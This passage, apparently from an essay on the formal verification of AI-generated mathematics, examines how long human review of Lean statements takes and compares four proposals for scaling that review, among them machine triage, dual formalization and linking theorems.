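This supports OpenAI's mathematical argument, but Zhou does not examine OpenAI's Lean definitions, so Nielsen could still have found a real fault in the code. To rule that out, someone would have to read the formal theorem and its definitions, including those of property (T) and the group von Neumann algebra.

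### How long review takes

Mei and Douglas formalized about 1,000 entries of the NIST function library in two person-months. At 170 working hours a month, that is about 20 minutes of human work per entry. Feng and colleagues' experts spent about eight person-months on 460 pairs of statements, or roughly three hours per pair. That time included collecting the context and a second review.

The 20 minutes don't measure how fast people read, because people may never closely read a statement that passes every check. In Mei and Douglas's project, agents write the statements and proofs, and each item must either pass the checks for its stage or go into a file with an explanation. An auditing agent makes the simple repairs, leaving people to concentrate on hard cases such as hidden assumptions and choices of definition.

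Even there, more statements have been proved than checked. Of the library's 8,833 numbered equations, the project has stated 1,326 in Lean, proved 1,142 and marked 641 as verified. At least 501 equations therefore have a complete Lean proof but no confirmation that the statement is right. The gap varies by chapter. For error functions and related integrals, 136 of 137 statements are verified, but for the hypergeometric function, 157 of 198 statements have proofs and only 52 are verified.

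At these rates, reviewing the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release would take between 100 and 870 hours, or at most about five months for one person. Theorems with long new definitions would take longer. The mathematical community could manage this work, and Buzzard writes in Xena that nothing is stopping people from doing the checks, but by mid-November nobody had done them systematically. A lack of willing reviewers may become a problem before the number of hours does.

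The effort of checking formal statements already affects how researchers use AI. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a forum thread started by Asher (2026), Kevin Barreto recalls pushing for Lean translations in the project that ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. The team decided against it because of the effort needed to check the statements, and had mathematicians grade written proofs instead. Earlier in the thread, Joseph Myers had argued that formalization could help separate the 137 wrong answers from the 63 correct ones, but would help less in deciding which correct answers were interesting.

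AI also increases the number of submissions but not the number of reviewers. *Formal Conjectures* reports that most recent contributions use AI tools. In the same forum thread, Yan Yablonovskiy describes one-time contributors who submit AI output blindly, and others who pass a reviewer's comments to an AI and send back the result. Yablonovskiy adds that the AI has become much better at this, but that a knowledgeable reviewer still has to find the problems.

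People can save time by reading closely only the statements that someone proves or builds on, but the number of these statements is rising too. All 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were open in August 2026, and by October 29, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 as solved. The premise that review can keep pace is therefore the least secure of the five, unless people find ways to read less.

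### Four ways to stretch review

| Proposal | What people still read | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| machine triage | the statements that the checks flag | the checks' verdicts on all other statements |
| reading only headline statements | the final theorem and any new definitions it uses | Mathlib's definitions and the comparison program |
| two independent formalizations, proved equivalent | the cases where the equivalence proof fails | that the two translators did not make the same mistake |
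| proofs linking new definitions to Mathlib | the statements of the linking theorems | Mathlib's definitions, and that the links determine the new ones |

All four also depend on Lean's kernel.

Triage can still leave experts with most of the reading. Mei and Douglas's checks flagged 373 of the 617 research statements in RLM25, so experts could skip only 40 percent of the collection. Experts also can't rely on a flag to identify everything that needs repair, because the best model Feng and colleagues tested found every defect in only 34.3 percent of the defective items.

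People can estimate the error rate among unread statements by reading a random sample. If they read 100 randomly chosen accepted statements and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 percent. A library of 100,000 accepted statements could still contain nearly 3,000 errors.

Reading only the headline statements works well when Mathlib has the necessary definitions. Rute recommends that challenge files for Comparator import nothing beyond Mathlib, because this gives both sides a clear target. Similarly, according to Lean's public leaderboard, each new problem in the Lean Eval benchmark goes through careful review and should need at most about a page of additional definitions. Reviewers then don't have to reread the statement for each submission.

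Writing every statement twice takes more work, but *Formal Conjectures* already encourages several formalizations of the same claim. If two translators each make mistakes in 5 percent of statements, independently, both will be wrong about 1 time in 400, and comparing their versions will miss the error only if their mistakes match. This calculation doesn't hold when the same thing misleads both translators. For example, if both follow the usual wording of the extreme value theorem, they will forget to exclude the empty set, and Lean will confirm that their versions agree.

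It is best to compare two versions before either has been proved. Once a prover can prove both separately, it can also prove them equivalent without using any connection between them. A prover that cannot settle either version has to use each one to prove the other.

Linking theorems can spare people from reading a complicated construction. On the forum, Buzzard, who opposes trusting AI to write definitions, suggested a test case using the space M_{g,n}, which describes curves with g holes and n marked points. People would define a functor, a rule that specifies which families of curves the space must describe. An AI would then prove that a space matching the rule exists. The rule determines the space up to isomorphism, so nobody would need to read how the AI built it. People would still have to get the rule right, and Buzzard considers even the statement that M_{g,n} exists "highly nontrivial".
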